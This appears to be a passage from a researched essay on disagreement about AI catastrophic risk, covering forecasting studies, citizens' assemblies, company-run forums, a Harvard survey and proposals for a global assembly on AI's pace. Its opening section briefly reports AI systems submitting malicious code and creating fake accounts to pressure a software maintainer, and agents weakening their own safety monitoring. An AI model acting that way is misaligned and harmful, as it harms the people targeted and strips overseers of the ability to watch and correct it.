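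Another crux, now partly answered, is whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after the system sought power, for example by hacking, manipulating people or getting around the developer's controls. The median sceptic put the probability at 5% and the median concerned participant at 30%.

AI systems have now shown the behaviour that the crux describes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had described agents weakening its safety monitoring. But the crux also requires the developer to shut the system down for that reason.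 Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved a model that failed its alignment tests, though cancelling a release is not the same as destroying a model.

The METR question still looks open, because it requires evaluators to find all three abilities under realistic conditions. But METR has found evidence for one of the concerned group's main arguments, that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

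These events also show a weakness in the method. Sceptics said in 2023 that real demonstrations would move them more than theory would. Some demonstrations now exist, but a sceptic can point out that nobody was hurt, while a concerned participant can point out that the models did it at all. Rosenberg and colleagues had warned that people would read the same wording differently. Asking the same 22 people the original question again would show whether any of them have changed their views.

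### Causes, values and a joint statement

Better forecasts would not reconcile the two sides if they disagreed about values. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview show popular with technologists. They used three language models to break guests' arguments into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgements. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, to find where each contradictory pair first diverged.

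On average, 40% of those root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts and 19% about current facts. Only 11% were about values, although premises about values, like those about current facts, were more common in the arguments than in the root disagreements. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superhuman AI, both regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with well-behaved AIs defending people against bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance after a failure. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, because guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but that sample was too small to rule out chance.

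Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the models seem to have summarised the guests reliably. A bigger limitation is that the study compared only people who took opposite sides on the same question, so it would miss a critic who thinks the podcast should be discussing biased software instead. Nobody defends extinction, so the guests could hardly differ in values there. Values are more likely to divide people over how much risk is worth taking to get cures sooner, which is the question accelerationists raise.

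Koçak and colleagues write that the institute's collaboration reached the same conclusion they did, which is only partly true. Rosenberg and colleagues did not test moral disagreement as a separate explanation. Their participants also disagreed about whether to trust long theoretical arguments, which is not clearly a dispute about either causes or values.

Another attempt at structured agreement followed two influential and opposed essays published in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years and soon escapes human control. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in charge. Later that year, writers from both sides published a joint statement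 in *Asterisk* magazine.

They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that today's systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions on their own. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of giving AI safe goals, and that governments should require more transparency and build the expertise to follow what companies were doing. On the central dispute, they agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly an AI that can do everything people can, and that it would stop being normal if strong AGI arrived soon.

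This does not seem to have changed anyone's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the last point because they doubt that such a system will arrive soon, and Kokotajlo's side could because they think it probably will. The agreement is useful because it makes the dispute one about timing, which events can settle. The practical points may matter more, because a legislator can act on them without deciding who is right. Roache and Savulescu's restatement of the bioconservative case had a similar aim, but here people from both camps signed the result.

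### Objections to the forecasting studies

The collaboration had only 11 people on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much the small groups affected their rankings of cruxes by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the original participants. The concerned group's top few cruxes stayed near the top, but the order of most of the sceptics' cruxes was largely noise. The lack of convergence is better supported, because it appeared in both the collaboration and the much larger tournament. Field's small survey of AI researchers also found that their answers barely changed after they read about the risks.

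The recruitment is harder to defend. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project and is a leading funder of AI safety work, recommended many of the concerned participants. People chosen this way can explain the case for worry well, but they are likely to share friends, employers and reading lists, and some may depend on the funder for their income, so they are among the people least likely to change their minds. This makes the study a hard test of whether argument changes minds, but a poor guide to how AI engineers or civil servants with no stake in either answer would respond.

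The organisers also looked for people who put the risk below 1% or above 10%, and only a few of the 22 started in between. The institute's question concerned only extinction and collapse, so the study provides little evidence about the AI ethics or accelerationist camps. Someone could put extinction at 0.1% because they think AI is harmless, or because they think its real victims are people wrongly refused a job, and both would count as the same kind of sceptic.

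Participants never met in person. Forum posts and hour-long calls are good for exchanging arguments but lack the personal contact that probably warmed feelings in Dallas. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest trying smaller groups, longer projects and face-to-face meetings. Meeting might improve relations, though seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were already satisfied with the other group. It is less clear that it would change forecasts, because the two sides already understood most of each other's reasons but still disagreed about which ones to trust.

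## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

Most participants in the forecasting studies had strong views about AI before they started. Because citizens' assemblies on AI choose their members by lot, few members belong to a camp. None of the three assemblies described below focused mainly on catastrophic risk or the pace of AI development, but in September 2026 two advocates proposed a global assembly that would.

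### Three assemblies

| | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland | Snohomish County, Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February–April 2024 | November 2025 | May–June 2026 |
| Organiser | Foreign ministry | EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, with the University of Geneva | Civic Genius, a non-profit |
| Members | 60 | 40 | 29 |
| Meetings | Three weekends | Two weekends | Three weekends |
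| Subject | The direction the EU should take on AI | AI and society | The county government's use of AI |
| Result | 9 key messages | 20 proposals | 35 recommendations |

Belgium sought citizens' views on AI through a panel during its presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. The presidency's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* includes the text that the panel's members approved on the last day. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested that a robot tax might pay for training. They also worried that a few companies, mostly outside Europe, were deciding how AI would develop, and thought such monopolies could endanger democracy. They asked politicians to follow up their work, and were surprised that the Belgian media had shown so little interest in it. The panel came just after EU negotiators had finished the AI Act, the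 main law it might have influenced.

The Belgian organisers surveyed members' attitudes to AI and democracy before and after the panel. But if six people in a group of 60 change their minds, the result moves by ten percentage points, so a survey like this can detect only large shifts.

EPFL's AI research centre organised the Swiss assembly on its own initiative. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, 734 people filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of them, about one in forty of the people invited, were willing to give up four days. These volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the respondents as a whole. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), 6.8% of them chose 8 or more, compared with 11.2% of all respondents.

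The organisers weighted the draw by age, sex, education and politics, which corrected some of this. Unlike South Korea's committee, they did not take people's opinions of the subject into account, although the questionnaire had asked about them.

The Swiss members wanted a federal AI office, help for workers who have to change careers, labels for human-made works, stronger copyright and long-term research funding. The assembly's host, a university AI research centre, could benefit from that funding, so the request would carry more weight if someone else had hosted. A university was otherwise a sensible host, since 57% of the survey's respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, and only 10% trusted technology companies.

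### Snohomish County

In 2025 journalists at two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, reported that local officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Two council members in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, then sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, Civic Genius sent letters to 15,000 random addresses and used software to pick a representative group from those who replied.

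Sources disagree about the size of the group. The National Civic League, which supported the project, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* give 40 members. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* give 29. The lower number fits the voting better, because one recommendation received 79%, which is possible with 29 voters (23 votes) but not with 40. Civic Genius probably recruited 40 people, and some dropped out.

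Members received $500 each and free childcare. They heard from law and technology professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, and studied a list of the AI tools the county already used. One member asked why they were there if the county was using the tools anyway. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, including one where a caller with a heart attack tries to get help from an AI phone operator. They then wrote proposals, stuck comments on one another's drafts, and voted anonymously on their phones.

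Of more than 50 proposals, 35 received the 80% support needed to pass. The members wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents, humans to make all final decisions, and an oversight board of experts, residents and employees to classify AI systems by risk.

The high threshold made the 35 recommendations more credible, but it also excluded proposals that divided the group. If all 29 members voted, any six could block a proposal. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace a whole department received 79% and failed by one vote. Most members never wanted to talk to a robot on the phone, but they argued over whether the county should drop a system when its error rate passed 15% or a figure closer to 5%.

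Two members told a KNKX reporter that their views had changed. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI every day, said that talking to the others had made him think about AI's social effects. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "just stop everything", but came to see that AI could help with services such as translation. Moralez also said that stopping everything was "completely not an option", which sounds partly like resignation, since the county already had the tools. The reporter had helped prompt the assembly and had spoken to its members as a guest.

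The Snohomish County Council had promised only to receive the civic assembly's recommendations on AI. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reports that the council recognised the assembly's work in July, which doesn't oblige it to adopt any of the recommendations. Jared Mead, one of the resolution's sponsors, expected some ideas to be "crazy and unimplementable" and others to be "awesome".

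### What the organisers asked

Snohomish's question was about the county's own use of AI, and the facilitators held members to it. Jessica Rhodes, who joined because she was "very against AI", complained that they kept steering members away from the environmental harm caused by data centres. She and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. The narrow question made sense, because a county council can change how its staff use AI but has no say over how fast companies develop it. However, because the question was so narrow, the 35 recommendations don't show what the members would have said about a slowdown.

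The Belgian and Swiss panels had much wider subjects and could have made catastrophe a priority. The Belgian panel wrote nine messages, and none of their titles mentions catastrophe or slowing down. The Swiss panel grouped its proposals under five themes, none of which was loss of control.

The Swiss public took the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously. In the survey before the assembly, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 81% for hacking and other malicious uses, 59% for job losses and 50% for biased decisions. The EPFL AI Center's summary lists job losses among the main concerns but leaves out uncontrollable AI. When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 21.3% of their choices went to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and 9.1% to preventing unemployment and supporting workers. Yet work became one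 of the assembly's five themes and uncontrolled AI did not.

One possible reason is that people write proposals about problems their government can solve. Switzerland can set up a federal AI office and retrain workers, but it cannot make a company in California wait. The members did mention both subjects in the general message that introduces their proposals. They wanted limits on AI's ability to make decisions on its own, and described AI as a "good servant, bad master". They also thought AI might be developing too fast for politics. They asked politicians to act without delay, but slowing AI down was not among the five themes. The Belgians were also struck by how fast companies were introducing AI, and they asked first for better public information.

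People on these panels who disagreed about AI still agreed on disclosure, human oversight and training. Many people in all three camps could also accept these measures, so the panels do not test whether an assembly could settle the dispute between the safety and accelerationist camps.

An assembly on catastrophic risk would have to consider both how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk is worth taking for benefits such as faster medical progress. Specialists who spent months on the first question still gave estimates more than a hundredfold apart, and there is no reason to expect 40 newcomers to do better in three weekends. On the second question, a newcomer's opinion is as legitimate as an engineer's. Organisers could separate the two by asking conditional questions, such as whether the government should require a slowdown if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, and then if it were 10%.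 Each camp could use the answers without giving up its own forecast.

### Forums run by technology companies

Technology companies have consulted more people than any of these panels. In 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Meta ran two more forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 participants. They covered how open chatbots should be with users, how to handle cultural sensitivities and how long to keep people's data, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. The Stanford lab's online platform, which uses AI to help moderate, has also hosted citizen forums on AI governance in Taiwan, according to The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation*.

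Meta used its forums to ask people how its products should behave. This is useful to Meta and probably to its users, but asking it assumes that Meta will keep building the products. A company that pays for a deliberation usually influences the question, and few companies would pay for one about whether they should slow down.

But the companies can act on the answers immediately. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. They trained a model on the results, and in some areas it gave less biased answers than the standard one. Landemore describes this as proof that public input can improve a model. But a small internal team wrote the new principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with comments from outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI paid ten teams in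 2023 to design ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks the company never followed it up properly.

### A talk at Harvard

A Harvard study measured people's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe before and after they heard an argument about it, so it bears more directly on the dispute between the camps. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected beforehand from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

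*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the results of an anonymous survey that 89 of about 180 attendees completed both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

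| How much people said they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Nine newcomers changed their views, while most of the ten self-described experts did not. These numbers are small, and Kestin and Soares accept that chance could explain why two of the experts became less worried. They also asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone whom Soares had just persuaded might have felt, looking back, that they had known little, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts.

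The study's headline result, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, also makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

There was no comparison group, but this matters less than usual because little else can have changed people's minds within an hour. A bigger problem is that the audience had just heard an author of the survey argue for one answer, and some may have wanted to agree with him. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of 50% even before the talk, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question. Nobody has checked whether the change lasted, and most of the changes in Dallas had faded within a year.

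Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. A simpler explanation is that the experts had heard Soares's case before and had already taken it into account. The survey results would also look the same if the experts were entrenched in their views.

The newcomers' confidence is more troubling. An hour with one advocate made the people who knew least more certain as well as more worried. Their confidence in their answers rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than anyone else's. Before the event, people's estimates had no significant link to how much they said they knew, but afterwards those who said they knew less gave higher estimates. Most members of an assembly on AI catastrophe would also be newcomers. Hearing many speakers over several days should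 help, but their conclusions could still depend heavily on who chose the speakers.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Eleven days after Amodei's call to slow down, Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed that a citizens' assembly should help decide how fast the most advanced AI is developed. Landemore (2023) had already argued for involving the world's citizens in governing AI. The new essay adds an argument that companies and governments cannot slow down by themselves.

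Landemore and Tang begin with two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. The main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules is "If we slow down, China wins," which gives the companies an excuse to keep racing each other. Landemore and Tang think that both races are stag hunts, in which nobody wants to slow down alone but each would if the others did. If they are right, the players need only assurance that the others will keep their word, not a world government. Many people instead describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so only a powerful authority could stop them.

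Assurance requires a way to check what each company is doing and a witness every side trusts. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the checking. But the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so rival companies have little reason to trust the verdict, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

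An example with invented numbers shows how assurance can change a company's choice. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to the company, racing is worth 4 whatever its rivals do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth 0. The company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all its rivals will too, because 40% of 10 is 4. If it has four rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is barely enough. If trustworthy inspections raise each rival's likelihood of slowing down to 95%, the chance that all four will is 81%, and slowing down is clearly the better choice.

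But the value of racing depends on how dangerous the company thinks AI is. Suppose that racing ahead is worth 15 if all goes well and −95 if it ends in catastrophe. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% values racing at 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 95, which is the 4 used above. A company that puts it at 1% values racing at about 14, which is more than it would get from a shared slowdown, so it would race even if it knew that all its rivals had stopped. With these numbers, the game stops being a stag hunt once a company puts the risk below about 4.5%.

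The main weakness of the argument is that Landemore and Tang assume a shared slowdown is worth more to everyone than a temporary lead, and the camps disagree about that. The chief executives who backed Amodei in September may share this assumption, in which case assurance could help them act on what they already believe. But assurance would not persuade an accelerationist, or a government that thinks the danger is small and the lead is valuable.

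### Obedience, speed and experts

A citizens' assembly cannot enforce its decisions. In an essay published a month before the one she wrote with Tang, Landemore proposed a global process to write a constitution for AI, and said it would bind people only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court can enforce the declaration, but campaigners and governments cite it, and its influence has grown over decades. Landemore admits that many signatories violate it daily. Countries or companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable terms for buying chips. But only governments and companies that had already agreed to cooperate could impose those penalties, and their agreement would have solved much of the problem.

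The national cases are not encouraging either. South Korea's government followed its panel when it had little to lose by doing so, and France's government dropped or weakened many of its climate convention's proposals despite the president's promise. A recommendation to slow AI development could be harder to follow, because a company that slowed down could lose its lead.

Another difficulty is speed. Landemore would ideally hold in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible over several years, ending with a global one, but acknowledges that there may not be time. The earlier essay therefore proposes three stages. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots, which reach around a billion people each, to ask users what they want from AI and what it should never do. Slower online discussions between people would then test and correct the resulting draft. National assemblies would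 follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the result.

Norms that take decades to gain influence are poorly suited to an AI race that may be decided in a few years. A typical citizens' assembly takes most of a year, during which AI companies can release several generations of models. An assembly could partly avoid this problem by setting limits in advance, such as which dangerous abilities should trigger a pause, and leaving inspectors to apply them.

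The first stage also conflicts with the independence that Landemore and Tang want from their assembly, because the companies' chatbots would ask the questions and summarise the answers. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that found that leading AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it compared. Some models were more secular or individualist than any of those countries. Landemore suggests having several companies' models debate one another, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

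Someone would also have to choose the experts. The Harvard audience shows how far a single speaker can move newcomers, and both races would give powerful organisations a reason to get their own speakers onto the programme. South Korea's method, which gave both camps a say over the organisers and the briefing, is the best model so far, but arguments between the two sides delayed the booklet. A global assembly would have to satisfy at least three camps and two rival governments, and a speaker acceptable to all of them might say little of substance.

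The United Nations is the most likely host, and Landemore's earlier essay calls it the natural convener of the final assembly. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other research and advocacy groups, wants the dialogue to include citizen deliberation. It has sent recommendations for the next session and is designing a toolkit for communities to hold their own assemblies. But the UN's members are governments, including the two competing in the AI race, so an assembly it hosted would have to work hard to show its independence from them.

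Ireland may hold a national assembly on AI. It has more experience with assemblies than most countries, and its politicians are used to responding to them. An Irish assembly could not decide how fast AI develops, because the AI Act is EU law and the companies building the most powerful models are mostly American or Chinese. But the government could ask members whether Irish ministers should argue in Brussels for a slowdown, which would be a more direct question about the pace of AI than the Belgian, Swiss or Snohomish panels received.
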